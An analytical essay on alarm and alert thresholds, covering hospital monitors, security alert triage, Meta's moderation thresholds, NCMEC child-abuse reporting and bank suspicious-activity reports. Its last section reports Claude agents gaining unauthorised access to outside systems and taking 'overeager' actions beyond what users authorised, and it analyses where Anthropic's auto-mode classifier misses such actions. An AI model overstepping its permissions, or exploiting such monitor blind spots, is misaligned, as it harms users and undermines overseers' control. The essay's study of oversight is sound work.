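Hospitals can remove many alarms with simple changes. Yousefinya and colleagues cite research in which delaying an oxygen monitor's alarm by about 15 seconds halved the number of alarms. In *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units*, Whalen and colleagues (2014) describe cutting audible alarms on one heart unit by 89%, largely by changing default settings.

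In the Dutch neonatal unit, a longer alarm delay would mean fewer alarms but could mean slower responses. The monitors already waited 10 seconds before sounding a low-oxygen alarm, and half of those alarms ended within another 10 seconds, so doubling the delay would remove about half of them. With the existing delay, a nurse who took the typical 55 seconds to respond would reach the infant about 65 seconds after the oxygen level fell. Doubling the delay would make that 75 seconds. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues cite research linking episodes longer than 60 seconds to death and disability in very premature infants. The longer delay might still be worthwhile if nurses in a quieter unit responded to the remaining alarms more than 10 seconds sooner, which a hospital could measure with the same cameras.

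Yousefinya and colleagues measured responses to alarms in an Iranian intensive care unit before and after training its nurses. They ran six four-hour workshops on electrodes, alarm limits and delays, and observed the unit for 100 hours before the workshops and 100 hours after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 552 | 255 |
| True alarms, including technical ones | 142 | 267 |
| Effective responses | 270 | 245 |
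| Effective responses as a share of all alarms | 38.9% | 46.9% |

After the workshops, false alarms fell by 54%, and the researchers report that the share of alarms with an effective response rose. The number of effective responses fell, but the total number of alarms fell faster. True alarms nearly doubled, so the number of effective responses per true alarm dropped from almost two to less than one. The researchers did not separate responses to true alarms from responses to false ones, so this drop doesn't show that the nurses got worse.

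Other results are more encouraging. Unanswered alarms fell from 298 to 175, and nurses answered 62% of alarms themselves, up from 43%. But there was no comparison group, patients may have been sicker in the second period, and the published tables give different counts of breathing-rate alarms after the training (33 and 69). The study did not measure whether patients did better or worse, and 200 hours in one unit would have been too little to show this because serious harm from a missed alarm seems to be so rare.

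### Security teams and their alert queues

Companies employ security analysts to read alerts from software that monitors their computers and networks. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 analysts and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*. The analysts attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers, which agrees with the alert records that Yang and colleagues studied.

Security analysts cope with alerts much as nurses do. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts suppress whole classes of alert, skim the queue by severity and rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. An attacker who knows this can try to set off only low-severity alerts. Prioritising alarms does not carry this risk in a hospital, because a patient's condition does not adapt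 to the nurses' habits.

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 studies of AI systems meant to relieve these analysts. Only nine used data from real security operations, and members of the review team had co-written four of those. Most of the others used public test collections. Only one of the 87 tested its system in more than one environment.

A few systems do have figures for both the work saved and the threats missed. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a model used at Sophos, which monitors other companies' security. The model learns from what analysts did with similar alerts over the past day, week and month, and closes an alert if its score is low enough. *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at the software company Broadcom that uses the command that started the suspicious program. It groups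 nearly identical commands from millions of past alerts, and gives a low priority to a new alert whose command fits a large, harmless group. DeepCASE, a third system that Ndichu and colleagues review, groups sequences of events so that an analyst can judge a whole group at once.

| System | Work removed | Reported misses |
|---|---|---|
| AACT | 61% of alerts over six months | 1.36% false-negative rate |
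| Carbon Filter | 82% of false alerts | At most 0.1% of malicious alerts |
| DeepCASE | 91% of analysts' workload | Risk underestimated in under 0.001% of cases |

The figures in the last column are not comparable. For AACT, a miss is an alert that should have gone into an investigation but was closed, and the model learns what should be investigated from analysts' decisions. If analysts habitually close alerts about some kind of attack, AACT will learn to close them too, and its miss rate won't rise. For Carbon Filter, specialists labelled a sample of just over 10,000 alerts, so even if most were malicious, 0.1% is only about ten alerts.

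A low miss rate can also mean a fair number of missed alerts. In a test on past alerts that AACT had not already closed, Turcotte and colleagues found a threshold that removed 34% of the queue and missed 1.5% of the alerts analysts had investigated. That would be about 2,400 missed alerts over six months, or 13 a day. The loss is smaller than these numbers suggest, because an average investigation contained more than five alerts and one may be enough to start it. A customer would want to know how many investigations had every alert missed.

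In the same test, the model would have missed 22% of the alerts that analysts investigated if it had used the usual threshold of 50%. Turcotte and colleagues considered a missed attack worse than a needless alert, and they chose a type of model with fewer misses over one with better precision.

AACT also has the problem of one-sided feedback described earlier, since analysts rarely see the alerts it closes. Turcotte and colleagues leave these alerts out of the training data so that the model isn't trained on its own guesses as if they were facts, but this removed 728,834 of 1.2 million alerts. Sophos would learn more about AACT's misses if analysts reviewed a small random sample of the closed alerts, though this would use up some of the time AACT saves.

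Removing most of the false alerts does not necessarily leave a manageable queue, either. One of Broadcom's customers received between 38 and 82 million alerts a day. If nearly all were false, removing 82% of them would still leave about 7 million on the quietest day. Even with that filter, analysts at such a company will go on ignoring almost all of their alerts.

### AI agents as alert readers

Newer systems give each alert to a language model that can search the company's logs, as a junior analyst would. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common designs for such an agent on 1,247 alerts from an attack simulation, 225 of which came from the attack itself. The best design missed 40% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70%.

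The agents' records show why. When a search returned nothing, the agents tended to treat that as evidence that the alert was harmless, although the search itself may have been bad. In such cases, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking an agent to review its own work made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones.

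Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second looks for objections, and a third decides. The system requires more evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, which works like a cost ratio but is built into the procedure instead of a threshold. It missed seven of the attack alerts (3.1%) and sent about 230 alerts to a person (18.4% of all alerts), of which about 12 would have been false alarms.

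The test was easier than it appears from these numbers. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about web-server errors, and neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample. Someone who escalated everything from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have missed only five attack alerts and raised no false alarms. The agents didn't know this in advance, and no real network separates attacks from harmless alerts so neatly. The result is good evidence that the new design fixes some recurring mistakes of the older ones, but we can't infer much from it about how many attacks the design would catch in a company.

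Simple rules do well elsewhere too. *CT0* (2026) used alerts from the same family of simulated networks to test a security model that ranked groups of alerts by type and rough count. An analyst who reviewed the quarter of groups that the model ranked highest would have seen 6% of the groups linked to attacks. Reviewing a random quarter would have found about 25%, and reviewing the quarter with the most alerts found 42%. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) tested five simple ranking rules on eight sets of alerts. Ranking by severity, by the build-up of alerts or by their variety put true alerts above false ones, but ranking by rarity or by regular timing did no better than chance. Sorting the queue by count costs almost nothing, so a security team offered an AI filter should ask how the two compare.

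### The public-health reviewers who abandoned their alerts

In one documented case, the people who received alerts stopped using them. The Delphi Research Group at Carnegie Mellon University monitors up to 5 million public-health figures a day, such as case counts and hospital admissions, for outbreaks and reporting errors. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group first set alerts for figures that strayed too far from their recent average, which produced tens of thousands of alerts a day for three reviewers.

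The reviewers gave up on the alerts and browsed charts by hand, guided partly by what they had heard on the news. They missed important events, especially in smaller regions. This is an extreme form of what the laboratory experiments found with unreliable alarms, but it is hard to call it fatigue. Three people each checking one alert a minute would need about 167 hours to get through a single day's 30,000 alerts. The reviewers had to ignore the list and find another way to choose what to look at.

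Joshi, Gormley and colleagues replaced the alerts with a ranked list that puts the most surprising figures first, and reviewers work down it for as long as it seems worthwhile. The team also added maps, filters and charts that show a region beside its neighbours. Over three months, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as before. They recorded up to 49 events in a session, up from one or two.

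The 54-fold gain is relative to browsing by hand, because nobody was using the alerts any more. Part of the gain came from the new screens. Reviewers were about five times as fast with the full system as with a bare ranked list, which suggests that ranking alone made them about ten times as fast as browsing. This estimate is rough, because the group tried the bare list in a different period and did not use it for official records. The people who built the system also evaluated it, though they registered their measures in advance.

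Ranking the alerts solved a problem that a better threshold might not have solved. When the alerts looked dull, reviewers could not tell whether the day was calm or the threshold was badly set. With a ranked list, they can see how surprising the top items are and stop when the items become ordinary. The cut-off then varies with the day's events and the reviewers' available time, as it should under the theory of limited review capacity.

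It also varies with the reviewers' patience. The evaluation counted only the events that reviewers recorded, with no independent list of the events that had happened, so it can't show whether outbreaks in small regions, which reviewers used to miss, now rank high enough for someone to see them.

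## Platform data on content moderation and mandatory reports

Moderators on a social media platform see only the posts that software sends them, and users see only the posts that neither the software nor a moderator has removed. Typically, a classifier estimates how likely each new post is to break the platform's rules. The software removes the post if this estimate is very high and leaves it up if the estimate is low. Posts in between go into a queue for moderators and often stay visible while they wait. A user's complaint can also put a post in the queue.

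The platform therefore has at least two thresholds. The lower one determines which posts moderators see, and the upper one determines which posts the platform removes without human review. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has others. According to FIRE, a US free-speech group, one determines when Meta shows a suspect post to fewer people without removing it. Another determines which posts moderators can skip. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes using language models to take posts out of the moderators' queue when they are very unlikely to break a rule.

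Raising the threshold for automatic removal reduces wrongful removals, but it either gives moderators more work or leaves more harmful posts up. Suppose 10,000 posts a day score between 90% and 95%, and 93% of them break the rules. If the software removes everything above 90%, it wrongly removes 700 of these posts. If the platform raises the threshold to 95%, it can send all 10,000 to moderators, who would need about 167 hours a day at a minute per post. Or it can leave them all up, which keeps the 700 allowed posts but exposes users to the 9,300 that break the rules.

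A false alarm in a moderator's queue is a post that breaks no rule, and it takes a minute to review. When a post is removed by mistake, people who would have wanted to read it never learn that it existed, as with a good email lost in a spam folder. But the post's author usually notices and can appeal, so platforms hear about mistaken removals more often than email providers hear about lost mail.

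### Meta raises its thresholds

In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (January 2025), Zuckerberg announced that Meta would require more confidence before removing posts. He called this a trade-off in which Meta would catch less bad content but remove fewer innocent people's posts. Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes, excluding its action against large-scale spam.

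Meta continued to search for illegal and severe violations but relied more on user reports for less severe ones. It turned off some automated systems that made too many mistakes and raised the thresholds of others. In some cases, it required several layers of review before a removal.

The table shows what Meta has since published about mistaken removals and violent and graphic content on Facebook, the category that changed most clearly. Prevalence is the estimated share of views that went to rule-breaking content.

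| Period | Mistaken removals | Prevalence of violent content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change in prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Early 2025 | US number halved | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Spring 2025 | US number down by over 75% | Increased | The effort to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | Under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% | Largely a change in how reviewers label samples |
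| Late 2025 | Steady, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software |
| Spring 2026 | About 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence roughly tripled, but the higher thresholds explain only part of the increase. The best evidence that they raised prevalence is from spring 2025, when Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed the increase to the company's own changes. Later figures are hard to compare because Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed the next increases largely to new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. Adjustments to the detection software then reduced prevalence by about a fifth, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), so the earlier settings had probably been letting some of this content through.

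Most other categories changed little. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between late 2025 and spring 2026. Unlike raising the threshold, improving the classifier can reduce one type of error without increasing the other.

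The change has serious weaknesses as a natural experiment. Meta altered its thresholds, its use of user reports and some of its rules at the same time, and prevalence no longer includes posts that the rules now allow. There was also no comparison group. Meta reported the early fall in mistakes for the US only but prevalence for the whole platform, so any harm concentrated in the US would be diluted in the prevalence figures.

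### Fewer mistakes, or just fewer removals

A platform that removes less will make fewer mistaken removals even if its judgement doesn't improve, as Social Media Today pointed out about Meta's figures. Take 100 removals in the US in December 2024, with 15 mistakes, the middle of Meta's range. A 75% reduction leaves about four mistakes. What happened to correct removals depends on how accurate the remaining removals were:

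| Share of later removals that were mistakes | Total removals | Correct removals (85 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 38 | About 34 |
| 4% | About 94 | 90 |

In the first case, Meta gave up 51 correct removals to avoid 11 mistakes. In the second, it removed slightly more harmful content than before and made far fewer mistakes. The number of removals in the US, or their precision, would show which case is closer to what happened.

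Meta's worldwide removals fell in some categories between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). Removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million to 3.4 million, and those for bullying and harassment from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. A 54% fall in removals, as for hateful conduct, could by itself halve the number of mistaken removals. But looser rules on hateful conduct would also reduce removals, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the thresholds.

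### The arguments over the change

Free-speech groups saw Meta's announcement as an admission of a problem. EFF (2025), a digital-rights group, was encouraged that Meta recognised how many mistakes automated flagging had caused, and cited reports that Meta had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. FIRE argued that automated flagging will always produce false positives, so human review is critical.

Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted in the third quarter of 2025. If the total was 200 billion, 0.1% would be 200 million items. Like overall accuracy, a share of everything posted makes the problem look small, because nearly all posts are harmless. Automated removal can also fail suddenly, as in late 2025, when a bug briefly more than doubled the number of mistaken removals.

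Critics say that looser moderation harms the people whom others target. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, covered a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, apparently about the same study, reports that hateful comments aimed at US lawmakers rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900.

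These are counts rather than shares of all comments, and politicians may have received more comments of every kind. Politicians could also have become more controversial for reasons unrelated to Meta. But total comments would have had to rise more than fourfold for volume alone to explain the increase in hate.

The study is consistent with Meta's claim that prevalence barely changed for most categories. Prevalence is an average over all views on Facebook, so it doesn't show how evenly harm is spread. About 47,000 extra abusive comments, counting both kinds, are far too few to affect that average, but they could matter a great deal to the few hundred people who received them.

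Relying on users to report the less severe violations has a similar effect. The person most likely to report a bullying comment is its target, who has already read it. A hateful post in a private group may go unreported if every member approves of it. Unlike a classifier's score, though, a user's report is evidence that somebody objected to the content.

### What the company's measures leave out

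Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company estimates what share of its removals are correct. Reviewers take a sample of removed content and decide whether each item broke the rules. Sometimes two people label an item, and a third settles any disagreement. The measure covers most enforcement actions.

This is a reasonable way to estimate precision, but Meta wrote the rules, removed the posts and judged whether the removals were correct. A person who thinks a rule is too broad would count as mistakes some removals that Meta counts as correct. The measure also gives every removal equal weight, whether the deleted post was a holiday photograph or a candidate's message the day before an election.

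Precision does not measure how much harmful content stayed up. Neither does the share of removals that Meta made before anyone complained, a figure it often publishes. Meta removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before a user reported them. That percentage would be the same if another billion scam advertisements had run without being reported or removed. Similarly, The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026) reports that Meta proactively found over 97% of the child exploitation content it acted on in early 2026, but that percentage does not account for content Meta missed.

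Prevalence is the measure that could reveal misses, because it doesn't depend on what the filters caught. But Meta is starting to use AI to measure it. If the AI that labels the samples makes the same mistakes as the AI that removes posts, harmful content that both overlook won't be counted. Sophos's security model has a similar weakness, since analysts' habits determine what counts as a miss. Having people label a random part of each sample without seeing the AI's answer would reveal much of the problem.

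Meta's precision figure also combines removals by software with removals by moderators, so it can't show whether moderators become less accurate as their queue grows. Meta could check this using the samples behind the figure, by grouping the moderators' removals by how many posts were waiting at the time and comparing the share of mistakes. It would also need a sample of posts that moderators left up, because a hurried moderator might approve too much rather than remove too much.

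### From a platform's filter to a police officer

When a post may show child sexual abuse, the platform's decision also affects the police. US companies that learn of such material on their services must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit. NCMEC tries to work out where the user or the child is and sends the report to police there.

NCMEC's CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, more than 99% of them from companies, according to the *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC escalated over 53,000 as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger, about 0.25% of the total, which is close to the base rate in the earlier example of 10,000 items. Many of the other reports also describe serious crimes, but an officer deciding where to start still has to find a similarly small share of urgent cases.

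The total number of reports is a poor measure of how much abuse takes place. It fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, after NCMEC let large platforms bundle reports about the same viral image or video. Souras, who testified to Congress for NCMEC, said that NCMEC had expected a drop because Meta, historically the largest reporter, began bundling in March 2024. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) found that the previous decade's growth in reports largely followed growth in the number of social media accounts. It also found that only about half of the firms it examined published meaningful and reasonably accurate data.

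Fewer reports can also mean more misses. When EU law stopped platforms from voluntarily scanning for abuse material in December 2020, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026). A change in privacy law can hardly have reduced abuse by that much. A temporary exemption later allowed scanning again, but it expired in April 2026.

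### Why police can't tell which report to open

*How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* (Stanford Internet Observatory, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 people at technology companies, police forces and non-profits, and on three days researchers spent at NCMEC. Many interviewees considered the system enormously valuable, but the number of reports overwhelmed officers, who could not tell which ones mattered most. For example, two reports might each describe a person who uploaded one illegal image. One might lead nowhere and the other to a child whom the uploader was abusing, but nothing in the reports would distinguish them.

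The researchers wrote in Lawfare that officers believe they spend time on reports they should have put aside and overlook others that could reveal ongoing abuse. The interviews can't show how often this happens, because officers rarely learn what an unopened report would have led to.

Companies could provide some of the missing information with little effort. The form has a box for marking an image as a likely meme, which means people are sharing it out of outrage or as a misguided joke. The material may still be illegal, but it rarely leads police to an abuser. When companies leave the box blank, police have to work through these reports to close them. The researchers blamed staff turnover, poor documentation and executives who would not assign engineers to the reporting software.

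Automation can also make a report legally harder to use. Companies often detect known abuse images by comparing a file's hash, a sort of digital fingerprint, with a list of hashes from earlier cases. This means staff don't have to look at a distressing file, but a US appeals court held in 2021 that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file unless the company had viewed it first.

NCMEC can't simply tell companies what to send. An appeals court held in 2016 that NCMEC is a government entity or agent. If it directed companies' searches, courts might treat them as warrantless government searches and exclude the evidence. NCMEC is therefore hesitant to give companies even written advice on good reporting.

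NCMEC classes a report as "informational" if it lacks enough detail for police to act on or concerns a viral image that many people have reported. NCMEC's *Briefly* puts the share of such reports at about 50% in 2023 and 22% in 2024, but says that better reports explain only part of the fall.

In March 2026, NCMEC gave Congress a detailed list of complaints about eight companies, summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Six of them show how differently a report can fail:

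| Company | Reports in 2025 | Some of NCMEC's complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly 11 million | Poor quality among 1.2 million reports on enticement and trafficking; duplicates |
| TikTok | Over 3.6 million | Routine reports of content unrelated to child exploitation |
| Amazon AI Services | Over 1.1 million | No location or suspect in any report |
| Snapchat | Over 752,000 | Police could not act on over 80% of those they gave feedback on |
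| Discord | Nearly 490,000 | Routine reports of adult or gory content; missing account details |
| Grindr | Over 111,000 | Only 4% contained any location |

A higher threshold might stop Discord from reporting gore, but it would not add a location to Grindr's reports. Some of those reports presumably concern real crimes, which a higher threshold would miss. Snapchat's 80% may not apply to all its reports, since police gave feedback on only some of them. Meta (2026) told the committee's chairman, Senator Chuck Grassley, that it was disappointed by how NCMEC had described its reporting.

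NCMEC found signs of misses as well. The gaming platform Roblox submitted very few reports of groups that push children into harming themselves, compared with the number the public submitted about the same activity on Roblox. The public's reports were a second source of information, like the staff investigations at the supercomputing centre. NCMEC also identified 11 occasions when Meta failed to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts.

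### Amazon's million false alarms

Amazon scans public web data for known abuse images before using the data to train AI models. In 2025 it removed 1,098,047 suspected items from the data and reported all of them to NCMEC. Amazon (2026) told Grassley that human review found 99.6% of them were false positives. The other 4,376, about one in 250, were abuse material.

Amazon deliberately chose a low threshold because it preferred false positives to misses. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026), a spokesperson described the threshold as "over-inclusive" and said it produced a high percentage of false positives.

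Amazon used the same threshold to clean its training data and to decide what to report. The threshold was sensible for cleaning the data, because losing a million harmless files from an enormous collection does almost no harm, while leaving in one picture of a child's abuse would be terrible. Reporting needed a different threshold, because every false alarm can take up an investigator's time.

Amazon could have afforded to check the files before reporting them. At a minute each, a million files take about 18,000 hours, or roughly nine people working full-time for a year. Amazon later reviewed them anyway and retracted 1,093,671 reports. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), Amazon now has people confirm what it finds on the public web before it submits a report.

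The false alarms also distorted public statistics. NCMEC received 67,000 reports connected to generative AI in all of 2024. Amazon alone then submitted about 380,000 in the first half of 2025, and NCMEC wrote of an "alarming increase". An essay from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, explained that the reports concerned matches with known images in training data, not AI-generated images. Amazon's letter later showed that hardly any of the 2025 matches were correct. Amazon's reports made up about 1.1 million of the 1.5 million AI-related reports that NCMEC counted that year.

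### Penalties on one side only

Under US law, a company with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence and up to $1 million for later ones. The law sets no fine for a needless report and largely protects companies from lawsuits over reports they make. In Takáts's model of banks, the same imbalance leads banks to file reports from which investigators learn very little.

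The duty to report covers only abuse that a company knows about. Coffren (2025), testifying for NCMEC, noted that platforms don't have to look for abuse, and that their reports don't have to be timely, detailed or consistent. The penalties therefore encourage a company to report every match that its software finds, but not to run the software. A company that scans carefully takes on the cost of reporting and the risk of a fine, even though this law would let it scan nothing and miss everything.

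Companies file more reports when the law requires them to report more kinds of crime. The REPORT Act of 2024 added online enticement of children and child sex trafficking to what companies must report. In 2025, reports of enticement rose by 158% and reports of trafficking by 323%. NCMEC welcomes the trafficking figures as a more realistic picture of a crime that companies used to leave unreported. But it also complained about 1.2 million reports from Meta, many of which were in these two categories and gave police too little information to pursue. The new duty probably revealed more real crimes and also produced more useless reports.

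Hughes and Dinzeo (2026) reported in *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* that state officials had described many of Meta's tips as "trash". Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, responded that federal reporting law was the reason for the excess tips.

Meta's numbers fit this explanation. The company had to answer to angry users when it removed too many posts, but to the government when it reported too few crimes. While it was raising thresholds for ordinary posts to avoid mistakes, the number of reports it sent to NCMEC each quarter from Facebook, Instagram and Threads rose from over 1.7 million at the start of 2025 to over 2.6 million at the end. Better detection or more abuse could also explain the rise.

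Public criticism has since put some pressure on companies to improve their reports. Grassley opened an inquiry into the eight companies in April 2026, and by August NCMEC said that all of them had significantly improved their reports. TikTok and Discord had reduced the amount of irrelevant content they sent, and Grindr had resubmitted about 7,000 reports with better location data. The committee's summary gives no new figure for the share of reports that police can use, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

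The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire* records that Roblox planned to change its reporting threshold to reduce reports that police can't act on. But NCMEC's main complaints about Roblox were that it failed to identify victims and reported too little of the most sadistic abuse. If Roblox tests the new threshold only against police feedback, it will learn which reports were useless but not which cases it failed to report.

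### How banks compare

US banks have a similar duty to report suspicious payments to FinCEN, a bureau of the Treasury. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The penalties are as one-sided as those for child abuse reports.

Banks do more sorting before they report. In 2017, 19 banks surveyed by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. For its training data, Amazon filed one report for every alert.

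Even so, a median of only 4% of the banks' reports led investigators to contact the bank. This figure comes from a trade group that wants lighter rules. It understates how many reports are useful, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting anyone. A report that nobody opens today may help them connect two suspects in three years. A needless bank report is therefore less wasteful than a needless hospital alarm, although a larger database returns more irrelevant results.

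Regulators have tried to reduce defensive filing, in which a bank reports a payment mainly to protect itself. In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking agencies clarified that a cash transaction just below $10,000 is not enough by itself to require a report, and that banks don't have to document each decision not to file. A bank that must justify not filing may find it quicker to file. But the guidance left the penalties for failing to report in place, so compliance officers still have a good reason to file when in doubt.

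## Company data on AI monitors that watch AI agents

The banks in that survey reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year. AI companies can have far more records of their own agents' actions. In 2026, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. A transcript records a session, including the user's instructions, the model's replies and its use of tools. Reading them all at a minute each would take about 4,000 people working for a year, and many transcripts take much longer to read.

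Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of transcripts in which software did nearly all the reading. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, to Claude for closer review. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some sessions with internet access, including one that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic noticed these sessions only while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems.

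Companies mostly oversee agents in one of two ways. The agent can stop before each risky action and ask a person, or a second model can review what the agent does and pass a few cases to people. The second model can block harmful actions if it reviews each one beforehand, but if it reads the transcript afterwards, it can only help limit the damage. Claude Code offers both permission prompts and auto mode, in which a classifier checks actions before they happen. OpenAI has a monitor that reads its internal agents' transcripts.

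### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude can read files and edit those inside the user's project without any check. The classifier reviews riskier actions, such as requests to outside services and shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision.

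The first stage quickly answers yes or no and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". If it flags an action, the model reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. The two stages' prompts differ only in their final instruction, so a few words largely determine each stage's threshold.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. It also used 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

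| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 | 850 (8.5%) | 40 (0.4%) |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 | 3 or 4 (6.6%) | 9 (17%) |
| Invented data leaks missed, out of 1,000 | 18 (1.8%) | 57 (5.7%) |

(No whole number of cases is 6.6% of 52, so that figure may be an average over several runs.)

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can correct the first stage's false alarms but not its misses. It allowed 95% of the harmless actions it reviewed and about 11% of the overeager ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

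The value of the second stage depends on how common overeager actions are, which the test doesn't measure. If one in 1,000 of the actions that the classifier reviews is overeager, the second stage prevents about 809 false alarms and adds about one miss for every 10,000 actions. It is then worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one action in 10,000 is overeager, that threshold rises to about 7,800 times.

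Some misses could do serious damage. In Anthropic's own use of auto mode, the classifier stopped Claude from shutting down hundreds of processors that were running training jobs. Other overeager actions, such as deleting a spare copy of some code, might lose somebody an afternoon of work.

By the earlier measure, the odds that an action is overeager rise about 11-fold if the first stage blocks it and about 200-fold if the full classifier does. The full classifier is a bit better than setting B in the worked example, but if one in 1,000 actions is overeager, about five in six of its blocks would still be false alarms.

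The miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate because it comes from only 52 cases. The classifier missed nine of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, and classifiers usually do better on cases they were tuned on. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The test therefore leaves out actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may be worse at catching those.

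Later tests found lower miss rates, but they used different material. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then tested it with synthetic attacks. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not publish false-alarm rates from before and after the change, so some of the gain could have come from simply blocking more.

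Anthropic says that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the classifier replaces. The classifier is a large improvement over letting Claude run unchecked, but arguably a step back from carefully reading every command.

### Why a retry costs less than an interruption

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. A person judging the action would have to stop what they were doing, work out what the agent was trying to do and decide whether to allow it. The hospital and laboratory evidence suggests that needless interruptions may also make people less careful about the next prompt, an effect that needless blocks don't have on the classifier.

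The threshold should be lower when false alarms waste less time. Suppose an interruption takes a minute of a person's time and a retry wastes the equivalent of five seconds. When misses are much worse than false alarms, the best threshold is roughly proportional to the time a false alarm wastes, so the classifier should block an action at about a twelfth of the probability of harm that would justify interrupting a person.

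Retries cause little disruption only while there are few of them. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and turns to the user. At the first stage's false-alarm rate, a session would reach 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 at the full classifier's rate. Long sessions are the main attraction of auto mode, so keeping the first stage's low threshold and dropping the second stage would soon bring back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

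The limit on blocks is useful because an agent that retries after a correct block might try something else harmful, and each attempt gives the classifier another chance to miss. The harm from a false alarm can also go beyond a retry if the agent abandons the best solution for a worse one, which the user may not notice.

Companies that use auto mode can see how often it blocks an action, but not how often those blocks are correct. Gusto, a payroll company, found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block. Anthropic describes this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. However, if the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and reviewed around 26 of them per session, about 10% of sessions would include at least one false alarm. Gusto's blocks could therefore be almost all correct or almost all false alarms. Someone would have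 to read a sample of the blocked actions to find out.

### What approval rates say about attention

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic infers that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. This greatly weakens the inference, because an attentive user would also approve nearly every prompt.

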